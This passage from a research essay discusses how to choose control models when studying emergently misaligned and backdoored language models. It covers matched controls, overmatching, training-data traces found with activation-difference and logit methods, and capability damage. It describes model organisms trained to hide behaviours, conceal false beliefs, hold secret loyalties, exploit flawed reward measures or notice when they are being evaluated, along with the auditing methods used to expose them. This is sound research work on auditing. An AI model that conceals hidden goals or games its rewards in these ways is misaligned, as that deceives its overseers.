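To measure the effect of recklessness, the researcher has to subtract one fine-tune's movement vector from the other's and then take the length of the result. The remaining 28% doesn't measure this effect, because it compares only the lengths of the two movements and ignores their directions in the seven dimensions. LLaMA moved about 0.57 units with reckless stories and 0.41 with safe ones (the unit is the average size of the starting model's activations). The difference between the two fine-tunes would be 0.16 if both movements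 pointed the same way, and √(0.57² + 0.41²), or about 0.70, if they were at right angles.

The direction of the movement did contain useful information. Nghiem and colleagues had trained a separate predictor for each model, on other datasets, to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from all seven coordinates. For LLaMA, it predicted 16.3% after reckless stories and 3.4% after safe ones, a much wider gap than distance alone gives. For Qwen, the predictions were 6.4% and 2.5%, and only one of the three reckless models crossed their 6% threshold for marking a model as dangerous.

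Even these pairs may differ in more than safety. GPT-4o wrote the safe stories for the experiment, whereas the reckless ones came from an existing dataset. If the new stories are longer or more hesitant, the comparison will reflect those differences as well as the difference in safety. Having one writer produce both versions of each story, with the same instructions on length and style, would further reduce the unintended differences.

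### Harmless data is not always neutral

Control models fine-tuned on harmless data can still give misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 conversations that express unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture but contain nothing toxic or dangerous. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to eight open-ended questions, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. When they repeated the experiment, training on 200 correct and practical answers about subjects such as manure and medical stool samples, 47 of the model's 1,039 coherent answers (4.5%) were misaligned.

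Gupta and colleagues use the term "benign-shift baseline" for the misalignment that harmless but unusual training can produce. Their exact rates depend on which model judges the answers, but they are close to some that other researchers have reported for plainly malicious data, including 4.0% after training on misaligned code. If a deviant model gives misaligned answers 5% of the time, the cause may therefore be the strangeness of its data rather than any malice in it. A control trained on conventional good answers would not reveal this, because its data lacks both the strangeness and the malice. Adding a control trained on strange but harmless data would help to separate the two explanations.

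Training data that is appropriate in its own setting can also cause misalignment in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples from settings where selection by sex is normal, such as livestock breeding. The share of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from between 0.6% and 3.4% before the training to between 29.2% and 51.1% afterwards. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, however, none of the models gave more than 1.8% misaligned answers. A researcher who checked one of these models only with the standard questions would have mistaken it for a normal control.

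In one case, a benign control became misaligned through its chat template. The label on a control's dataset is no better a guide to the model's behaviour than the label on a deviant dataset. It makes sense to test each control both on broad questions and on situations that resemble its training data but call for different behaviour.

### Choosing controls from an existing population

When researchers collect finished models instead of training their own, they can't decide how the controls were trained, so they have to choose carefully where the controls come from. Epidemiologists often teach this with *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (1981), in which Brian MacMahon and colleagues compared 369 patients with pancreatic cancer to 644 other hospital patients. They estimated that people who drank up to two cups of coffee a day had 1.8 times the risk of people who drank none, and that people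 who drank three or more had 2.7 times the risk.

The controls were patients of the same doctors who had treated the cancer patients, so both groups had reached the same hospitals by a similar route. But many of those doctors specialised in digestive disorders, and people with digestive trouble often cut down on coffee, so the controls probably drank less of it than the population that produced the cancer cases. Later studies mostly failed to confirm the result.

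Even a modest shortfall of coffee drinkers among the controls distorts the odds ratio. Suppose coffee has no association with the disease, and 90% of both the cancer patients and the population drink it. If only 80% of the controls do, the odds ratio is (90 × 20) / (10 × 80), or 2.25, instead of 1.

Controls taken only from companies that screen their training data, as in the invented example of 10,000 uploaded models, have the same flaw. Where the researcher finds them determines their exposure.

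### Why matched controls need a matched analysis

Matching has different consequences in experiments and in case-control studies. In an experiment, the researcher matches before the outcome exists. If both fine-tunes use the same prompts, differences in prompts can't bias a simple comparison of the results.

In a case-control study, the researcher selects models by outcome, first finding deviant models and then looking for normal ones that resemble them, for instance by taking one control from the same laboratory for each case. Pearce (2016), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, explains that matching does not remove confounding by the matched factor. It can even create a new bias, so the analysis has to take the matching into account.

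In an invented example, laboratory A often trains on unscreened data and laboratory B rarely does. Both laboratories have one deviant model for every 10 normal ones when the data is unscreened and one for every 30 when it is screened, so the laboratory itself does not affect how common deviant models are. A researcher finds all 200 deviant models and matches each with a normal model from the same laboratory.

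| Laboratory and data | Deviant models | All normal models | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unscreened | 90 | 900 | 75 |
| A, screened | 10 | 300 | 25 |
| B, unscreened | 25 | 250 | 10 |
| B, screened | 75 | 2,250 | 90 |

In the full population, the odds ratio for unscreened data is (115 × 2,550) / (85 × 1,150), which is exactly 3. In the matched sample, with the two laboratories combined, it is (115 × 115) / (85 × 85), or about 1.8. Laboratory A, which uses a lot of unscreened data, made only a third of the normal models but supplies half of the controls. Matching has therefore made the controls' histories too similar to those of the cases, which hides much of the association.

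The remedy is to analyse each laboratory separately and combine the results. The matched sample gives (90 × 25) / (10 × 75) = 3 in laboratory A and (25 × 90) / (75 × 10) = 3 in laboratory B. *Case-control matching* (2018), by Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland, likewise treats matching as selection that the analysis has to correct. Matching improves precision because it ensures that every laboratory with cases also has controls to compare them with. Pearce adds that the researcher doesn't always have to keep the original pairs together. With only two large laboratories, adjusting for laboratory is enough.

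When each deviant model has its own matched control, the pair is the unit of analysis. For example, a researcher might have 60 pairs, each with a deviant model and a control fine-tuned from the same starting model on the same training prompts. The researcher then checks whether a particular sparse autoencoder feature fires in each model on a fixed set of neutral texts.

| | Fires in the control | Silent in the control |
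|---|---|---|
| **Fires in the deviant model** | 20 pairs | 18 pairs |
| **Silent in the deviant model** | 6 pairs | 16 pairs |

The two models agree in 36 pairs, so only the other 24 provide evidence about which model is more likely to have the feature. The feature fires only in the deviant model in 18 of these pairs and only in the control in 6, so the matched odds ratio is 18 / 6 = 3. The estimate is rough because so few pairs are informative, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.6. The interval would be wider if many of the pairs shared a starting model, because such pairs are not independent.

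Ignoring the pairs gives a smaller odds ratio. The feature fires in 38 of the 60 deviant models and 26 of the 60 controls, so the ratio is (38 × 34) / (22 × 26), or about 2.3. In a case-control study this would underestimate the association within pairs. In an experiment it is valid for the models as a whole, but readers may find the difference in percentages more useful. That difference is 63% minus 43%, or 20 percentage points. It equals (18 − 6) / 60 and is the same with or without the pairing.

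### Matching on too much

If matching on prompts helps, it may seem that matching on everything else would help more, including length, vocabulary, tone and even the strength of the behaviour. *Overmatching* means matching on something that carries the effect or follows from it, so that the effect is hidden or distorted. Suppose that salt causes strokes by raising blood pressure:

salt → blood pressure → stroke

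If researchers match each stroke patient with a healthy person who has the same blood pressure, they could find that the two groups eat similar amounts of salt and wrongly conclude that salt doesn't contribute to strokes. Matching on age wouldn't cause this problem, because salt can change a person's blood pressure but not their age.

The corresponding risk for language models is clearest with tone. Imagine a deviant dataset that gives bad medical advice in a contemptuous voice. If the control dataset gives good advice in an ordinary voice, the activation difference may reflect only rudeness. The researcher could instead make the good advice equally contemptuous. In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues recommend matching contrasting sets of examples on topic, length, tone and style, which is usually sensible for test data. For training data, it is a mistake if the contempt is how the dataset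 makes the model deviant. A model that learns to despise the people it talks to might mistreat them in many ways, and a control model trained on the rewritten advice would learn the same contempt.

Some evidence suggests that the tone of training data can affect unrelated behaviour. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on toxic or benign public comments that contained no code, then tested the security of the code the models wrote. The toxic comments raised the rate of vulnerabilities by 34%, more than twice the rise from the benign ones. Toxic and benign comments may also differ in subject, so the result doesn't isolate tone, but it does count against treating hostility in the data as a superficial difference.

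Training a model on each of the four combinations of advice and tone would show what matching on tone removes. The figures in this invented example are the percentages of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

| | Ordinary tone | Contemptuous tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** | 1% | 14% |
| **Bad advice** | 8% | 24% |

The deviant dataset's full effect is 23 percentage points compared with good advice in an ordinary tone, and 10 points compared with the control, which gives good advice in a contemptuous tone. Both figures are correct, but the second measures only the effect of replacing good advice with bad when the tone is already contemptuous. Reporting it as the effect of the deviant dataset would omit more than half of the full effect.

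If the model trained on contemptuous good advice had misbehaved at a rate of 1% instead of 14%, matching on tone would have had no drawback, because contempt alone would not make the model misbehave. The matched control would then be the better choice for studying activations. A feature that appeared equally in that control and in the deviant model would be a sign of contempt, not of broad misalignment. Contempt might still be harmful in combination with bad advice, and only a comparison with the model trained on bad advice in an ordinary tone could show this.

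## Traces of the training data's subject and style

Thousands of training examples may share a subject as well as a tone. If every example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by raising the probability of baking words in every context, because nothing in the training set penalises this. Its activations may then show traces of the baking data even when it processes a text about football or tax law. Averaging over unrelated texts doesn't remove this constant trace, which may look much the same whether the baking advice was good or bad.

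Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, use the term salience for this effect, in which training on narrow data makes the task's concepts too prominent in the model's representations. They also say that narrow data leaves most of a model's behaviour unspecified, since the training never tests it, and they suspect that what a model learns this way is more fragile. Slocum had implanted false facts in models to create test cases for auditors. Two other researchers used the logit lens to find the false fact in the models' activations before anyone had asked about it, which made the test too easy.

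### The Activation Difference Lens

That informal finding grew into *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, starts from the five vectors described earlier, which are the average activation differences at the first five tokens of unrelated web text. They interpret these vectors in two main ways.

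The first is a Patchscope, which turns each vector into a ranked list of tokens. The list depends on how strongly the researchers scale the vector, so they try 30 scales and have a language model choose the one with the most coherent set of words. They also use three different prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly with all three, because words from a prompt can contaminate its list. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training data, depending on the starting model and the kind of training.

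The second is steering, in which the researchers add the vector at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests. They use the greatest strength that still produces coherent text. When they asked the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?" and then recommended high-growth stocks.

To measure how informative the token lists and steered answers are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also question the starting model and the fine-tuned model before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the broad idea was right. A second group of agents saw only ordinary answers to the 20 requests and otherwise had to rely on questioning the models.

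The tests covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that implanted false facts, six were trained on bad advice, and six were secret-word models. The last was trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
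|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace is also easy to read. A weaker version of GPT-5, acting as the agent, succeeded 97% of the time with the lens and 12% of the time without it.

The agents succeeded mostly by identifying the subject of the training data. For a model trained on bad advice, a grade of 2 required either naming the topic or noticing that the advice was bad, so an agent could pass by reporting that the model had trained on medical text. The lens worked just as readily on harmless oddities such as the fondness for cats. None of the 33 models was a control trained on good advice about the same subject, so the 91% doesn't measure how well the lens would distinguish a model trained on bad medical advice from one trained on good advice.

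### Removing the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting, in which a model learns features of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. They tested this by running both models on the same text and replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the starting model's:

h̃ = P h(start) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

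Here δ̄ is the average activation difference at one position. The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. Suppose activations have three dimensions and δ̄ points along the first. If the starting model's activation is (1, 5, 2) and the fine-tuned model's is (4, 6, 2), the new activation is (1, 6, 2). This removes the change along δ̄ but keeps the change in the second dimension.

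The fine-tuned model then continues its computation from the new activations, and the researchers measure how its loss changes. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a higher loss means worse predictions. If the trace is overfitting, removing it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary text.

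In small Qwen and Llama models with implanted false facts, both things happened. In a small Gemma model, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data but also rose slightly on ordinary text. For comparison, the researchers repeated the replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between the starting model's activations at two random tokens of chat data. These replacements had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama but did more harm in Gemma. On ordinary text, they harmed Gemma about as much as removing the trace did, but on the fine-tuning data they did far less harm. Minder and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's representations so much that restoring the original values along almost any direction does damage.

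The experiment gives good evidence that the trace helps a model predict its training data and, in two of the three models, makes its predictions worse on other text. But it can't distinguish a trace of the subject from a trace of the deviant content. Every document in the cake-baking set is about cakes, and the set as a whole promotes the same false claims about them, so removing a direction that represented either the subject or the false claims would raise the loss on those documents.

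### Diluting the training data

If the trace comes from what all the examples share, adding unrelated examples should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact in each training set and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. Even the smallest addition made the trace much weaker. With 40,000 passages added, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

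The false beliefs also became weaker. In the Llama model, the trace fell to the level of the comparison measurements at a ratio of 1:0.1, but the model's belief score, an average of three tests of whether it accepted the false fact, dropped too. Belief fell considerably less in Qwen and Gemma, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

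For emergent misalignment, the trace was more clearly separate from the behaviour. The researchers retrained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with and without unrelated chat data. Mixing in chat data weakened the trace but only slightly lowered the rate of misaligned answers, which depended far more on the choice of dataset. Most of what the lens detects therefore can't be the misalignment itself, or the trace and the rate would have fallen together.

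Broad training leaves much less to find. When Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with the versions from before chat training, the lens showed no clear trace, apart from seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" at one position in one model. They also examined three image-reading models that other researchers had trained on biomedical, food or remote-sensing images. The traces were faint, though the agent could sometimes name the subject.

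The form of the training data may matter as well as its breadth. Wang and colleagues trained Llama models to make biased choices in multiple-choice medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. On a scale where 1 means the lens shows no relevant tokens, every version trained without added chat data scored at least 0.989, while models with the implanted cake-baking claims scored about 0.75 to 0.78. One possible reason is that the medical models learned only to output an answer choice, so training never rewarded them for predicting medical prose.

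Researchers who want realistic test cases have good reason to avoid these traces, but the traces aren't always artefacts. Cloud and Slocum note that a tendency to scheme might be salient in a future model even when the model isn't scheming. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, and anyone studying those models would want to know about any traces.

### Traces in the output probabilities

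Weakening the trace in the averaged activations does not remove it from the model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for it in the logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. For each token v and each text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit(v | x, fine-tuned) − logit(v | x, start)

By default, the method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 unrelated texts, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in the lists. A token that fine-tuning made slightly more likely everywhere can rank highly even if the model would almost never output it. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio, including 1:2, and agents that used it received higher grades. Finding no relevant tokens with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the training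 data's subject left no trace in the model.

In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then to conceal them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One token was "chocolate", which matches a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The token gives an auditor a useful lead, but it doesn't show whether the model adds chocolate to recipes, avoids it or was just trained on a lot of text about it. The results also depended on the texts used. Colour words appeared when the texts were Spanish or multilingual, which matches another belief, that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. Neutral English text works well for finding a constant trace, but it may miss a behaviour that depends on the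 prompt.

Output probabilities can also help identify the training texts themselves. A standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines several measures of this kind, using the starting model as a reference, to judge whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. An unusually large fall in perplexity from the starting model to the fine-tuned one suggests that the document was included.

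An auditor testing whether a passage was in the training data can also mistake the effects of subject and style for evidence that it was. In an invented example, fine-tuning lowers the perplexity of a medical passage from 12 to 6, so the average log-probability per token rises by log(12/6), or 0.69. If the perplexity of similar medical passages that were certainly not in the data falls from 12 to 7, their log-probability rises by 0.54, and only the remaining 0.15 is specific to the first passage. The auditor therefore needs comparison texts with the same subject and style as the passage, just as an interpretability researcher needs a comparison model trained on data with the same subject and style.

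### Style and format

A control model's training data can match the deviant model's in subject but not in style, or the reverse. Kocher and colleagues found an unusually pure trace of style in a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. They used a statistical method to group tokens that tended to rise together. One group concerned baking and another concerned code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. A researcher who compared this model with one trained on accurate documents without such headings would find a reproducible difference unrelated to false beliefs.

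The training data's style can also affect the answers from which researchers collect activations. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a Qwen model trained on insecure code often replied with code to unrelated questions. Activations recorded on each model's own answers would then differ partly because code differs from prose. Giving both models the same text and chat template avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove a trace in the model itself that stays constant across inputs.

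The insecure-code model was hard to study because it was rarely misaligned and a third of its answers were incoherent. Turner and colleagues therefore built the datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice that many later studies use. To check whether the new models' answers stayed on the training subject, they had language models score how much each answer mentioned medicine, finance, sport or code. For the model trained on reckless sports advice, 90% of misaligned answers were not about sport, and the medical data caused no noticeable drift towards medicine. Yet the Activation Difference Lens could reveal the training subject of models trained on these same datasets, so a model's activations may contain traces of the subject even if its answers never mention it.

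Models trained on the new datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for models trained on insecure code. A reader of the study objected that the new datasets also resembled the test much more closely. The training examples and the test questions were both requests in plain English, many of them for advice, whereas a model trained on insecure code had to generalise from code to conversation. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme or murder is still a large step.

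Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of format directly. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the advice, did the same with unpopular artistic tastes, and turned insecure code into conversations about coding. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice and chat versions with every model and dataset they tried, and lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

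They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each model. This direction is a difference between averages of the model's own activations, and it can be used to increase or reduce the model's misalignment. Earlier research had found that these directions were very similar across datasets. The table gives their average cosine similarity over all layers.

| Starting model | Training sets compared | Formats | Similarity |
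|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Both advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | Advice and code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | Advice and code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Advice and chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Advice and code | 0.46 |
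| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Advice and code | −0.12 |

In Qwen, bad medical advice had more in common with unpopular tastes in a similar format than with the same medical advice in a different format. Someone who studied only advice datasets could easily have concluded, wrongly, that misalignment has one universal direction. Acting on that conclusion could have made a model more misaligned. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction increased them to 15.28%.

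A constant trace can't fully explain these results. Each direction is a difference within one model, so anything present in all of that model's activations should largely cancel. Format also seems to influence where the misbehaviour appears. Li and colleagues found that models misbehaved more on prompts that the starting model represented as similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and misalignment. The code-format models may therefore be less misaligned on chat questions partly because those questions are further from their training data. Rewriting advice as code also changes more than the layout, because medical advice inside a Python function looks less like something a person will act on.

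Attempts to remove one trace can introduce another. When Wang and colleagues mixed chat data into the training of their biased medical models, a language model could more easily tell the models' reasoning from the starting model's in all six comparisons. The chat data contained many formatted lists, and 11.1% of the fine-tuned models' reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the starting model. A different chat dataset made the reasoning terse, with about half as many lines. A control trained without the same chat data would differ from these models in style as well as in bias.

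Classifiers trained on activations or text can have the same problem. *Style or Content? (2026)* describes classifiers trained to recognise writing styles. When the styles in the training data shared no content, the classifiers kept representing content because it helped predict the style. After 20 passes through the data, the researchers could still use these representations to match texts by content with more than 80% accuracy. When the styles shared all their content, this accuracy was below 20%, and the classifiers still recognised the styles well. Testing on new examples doesn't reveal the problem if they have the same overlap of style and content. A probe for deviance therefore needs examples of both good and bad content in every style.

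### What a matched control removes

Suppose a researcher compares a model trained on bad medical advice with a control trained on good answers to the same questions, and one writer wrote both sets of answers in the same format and at the same length. Both models should acquire traces of medicine, advice-giving and the writer's habits. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes these traces to the extent that both models acquired them equally.

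The two models' shifts toward medicine may not be equal. In an invented example with two dimensions, the first represents medicine and the second represents something that only the bad advice produces. The deviant model has moved by (6, 3) from the starting model, and the control by (4, 0). Their difference is (2, 3), which still has a substantial medical component. This could happen if the model gives bad answers lower probability, so that training on them causes larger updates. In the experiment described earlier, reckless sports stories similarly moved activations further than safe ones.

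The researcher could instead remove everything along the control's movement, using the same projection as in the ablation test. That leaves (0, 3), which has no medical component. However, the projection would also delete any deviance that lies in that direction. For example, if the model has come to treat medical questions as opportunities to do harm, part of that change may be inseparable from its representation of medicine. Reporting both results would show how much the findings depend on this choice.

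Subtracting the control also adds the control's own peculiarities to the result, with the opposite sign. For example, good medical advice tends to mention exceptions and recommend seeing a doctor, while bad advice is often blunt. The difference would then include a lack of caution, which could also appear in a blunt model that gives good advice. Rewriting the good answers to be equally blunt would remove this component, but would overmatch the datasets if bluntness is part of how the data causes harm.

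A control with sensible answers cannot separate the effect of badness from the effects of other features that only the bad answers have. Turner and colleagues made a second version of their medical data with much worse answers to the same questions. Where the original recommended an unsuitable iron supplement, for example, the new version told the user to eat a rusty nail. Training on the new version caused significantly more emergent misalignment. Its answers are more harmful than the originals but also stranger, and sensible answers differ from them in both ways.

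Even a well-matched pair of models can differ for reasons unrelated to the content of their training data. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares models trained on correct and incorrect answers, with the same architecture, settings and amount of data. It reports that LoRA fine-tuning leaves a substantial signature in the activations regardless of the training data, and it requires a separate control for that signature before attributing any difference to dishonesty.

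The best way to guard against traces of subject and style is to vary both. A researcher could train pairs of models on good and bad medical advice, good and bad financial advice, and secure and insecure code, then repeat each pair in the other format. Each pair gives its own difference between the deviant model and the control. A direction that recurs in all of these differences is unlikely to represent medicine or Python. If it recurs only among the advice pairs, the researcher should limit the finding to models trained on bad advice. It also helps to apply the Activation Difference Lens to what remains after the control is subtracted. If the top tokens are still "patient" and "dose", the control has not removed the traces of medicine.

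## Capability loss, and when to adjust for it

Fine-tuning on narrow data can damage a model as well as leave traces of the data in it. A deviant model may reason less clearly than its starting model, follow instructions less reliably or contradict itself, and its activations are likely to reflect these changes. If the control fine-tune suffered less damage, part of the difference between the two models is due to the extra damage rather than to deviance.

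### Damage that standard benchmarks miss

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal note from the first weeks of a project, tests three public collections of model organisms for damage. The first contains models trained to play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one. The second, AuditBench, contains models with hidden behaviours such as secret loyalties, and the third contains emergently misaligned models. The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and instruction-following with IFEval, which uses instructions a program can check. They also measured needless refusals, perplexity on a million tokens of web text, and how decisive each model's preferences were.

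To measure decisiveness, researchers have a model choose between many pairs of items, fit a set of preferences to its choices, and average

|2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

over the pairs, where P(x ≻ y) is the fitted probability that the model prefers x to y. A pair contributes 0.8 if the model prefers one item 90% of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random.

Most of the organisms did well on MMLU, but their instruction-following dropped considerably, their perplexity rose, and almost all of them became less decisive. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for its own versions of four AuditBench models. On a scale of 0 to 100, average decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4 in Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 in Llama-3.3-70B. If all of Qwen's preferences were equally strong, it would now choose the preferred item 67% of the time instead of 83%. The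 Qwen models also became worse at telling fiction from reality. They gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, although their training documents had nothing to do with him.

Some AuditBench models also repeated their training data in unrelated conversations. Their synthetic training documents described PRISM-4, a fictional AI system built by a fictional institute called Nexus. Arcadia Alignment found mentions of PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% answered prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour in answer to a prompt unrelated to AI, so an auditor could discover it just by reading enough completions.

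One Qwen model, trained to defer to users, also used its thinking blocks correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. A researcher who had worked on AuditBench replied that the Qwen models were trained without reasoning, in a new chat template without thinking tags. If so, the template caused the drop, not the training to defer. The main AuditBench results came from the Llama versions.

Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak because the MMLU losses were small, perplexity is a poor measure for chat models, and nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions. They agreed that the planted behaviours were too prominent for a realistic test of auditing tools, but saw no problem for studies of emergent misalignment or extreme characters.

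That is reasonable if the study only asks how bad data changes a model's behaviour, but less so if it compares activations, because the researcher then has to know whether a difference reflects misalignment or damage. *on model organisms 1*, by a member of the same team, draws a distinction from biology. Some researchers disable a gene in a mouse to learn what the gene does, so any harm that follows is a finding. Others breed mice that develop cancer to learn about human cancer, so any peculiarity that human patients don't share is a flaw.

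*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that training slightly lowered its model's benchmark scores and made its answers much shorter. The researchers accepted this because short answers didn't interfere with their experiments. Anyone who averaged activations over whole answers would have to be more careful about answer length.

### Models that contradict themselves

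Emergent misalignment researchers often describe a deviant model as having a persona or a goal, which assumes that the model is fairly consistent from one answer to the next. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested this by asking models the same question repeatedly. They wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a consistent model has little reason to vary, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread as

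H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The exponential of H gives an effective number of positions. For example, answers split evenly between two positions have H = 0.69, and e^0.69 is 2.

The 16 ordinary chat models averaged 0.06, or 1.06 positions per question, while GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times before this fine-tuning and gave five incompatible identities after it. Another GPT-4.1 fine-tune, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked about their own identity as when they asked about the model's. Averaging the activations of a model this inconsistent over many answers could produce a direction that represents none of its positions.

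The inconsistency could be a symptom of lost capability. The insecure-code model scored 78% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 94% for its starting model. A model trained to exploit flawed measures of success fell to 74%. These two models were also the most inconsistent, so Graham and colleagues say they can't separate inconsistency from capability loss in them. But the Hitler model scored 95% and still contradicted itself. When they added written reasoning to the insecure-code training answers, the resulting model scored 93%, but its spread fell by only 0.27, to about ten times the average for ordinary chat models.

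Narrow training may be enough to make a model inconsistent, even when the data isn't malicious. Models trained on economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant also contradicted themselves more than their starting model, though they did no worse at maths. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored their consistency. The experiment was small, and the mixture may have weakened the slant too. Even so, researchers who find a feature in an inconsistent deviant model should check whether it also appears in models made inconsistent by harmless narrow data.

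### Three checks for a model organism

The three checks that Wang and colleagues apply to model organisms rely on the following measures.

| Criterion | Measures |
|---|---|
| The planted behaviour appears when it should | How often it appears on prompts that contain its trigger, and on similar prompts without the trigger |
| General capabilities survive | MMLU accuracy, the quality of ordinary conversation as scored by a language model (MT-Bench), and accuracy in the training domain |
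| Outputs and activations look natural | How well a judge can tell the organism's maths reasoning from the starting model's, and how many tokens from the Activation Difference Lens relate to the training objective |

They rescale the capability and naturalness measures so that 1 means indistinguishable from the starting model. For capabilities, the score is the organism's result divided by the starting model's, capped at 1. For reasoning, the score is 2(1 − d), also capped at 1, where d is the judge's accuracy. A judge with 50% accuracy is guessing, so the score is 1. At 75% accuracy, the score is 0.5.

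Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 small Gemma models from an earlier project. Each model recommends for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule, such as approving only cars built in 2010 or earlier. The rules are decision trees one to four levels deep, with 20 models at each depth. The original researchers had used supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a counterpart of each model with DPO, on the same rule and to at least 95% accuracy. The original models kept 86% of the starting model's conversation score, and the judge recognised their reasoning about 77% of the time. The DPO models kept about 94%, and the judge was right only 53% to 58% of the time. Much of the damage therefore came from the training method rather than the rule.

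Their other remedy is to merge the fine-tuned model with its starting model by averaging the weights:

W = (1 − q) W(start) + q W(fine-tuned)

At q = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model, and at q = 0 it is the starting model. They tested this on their Llama models with clinical biases. Some of these models have the gender bias towards rheumatoid arthritis, some favour aggressive treatment for young patients, and others favour low doses for Asian patients. In one model with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, but at 0.6 the rate was too low to count as a reliable bias. Lowering q over the whole range they tested raised the model's accuracy on general medical questions from 82% to 97% of the starting model's.

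The table gives the average accuracy on general medical questions, as a fraction of the starting model's, for models that showed their bias reliably.

| Bias | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

An age-biased model from the first column is worse at medicine than the starting model, so some of the activation difference between them could reflect lost medical knowledge.

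### Less damage can make a behaviour easier to find

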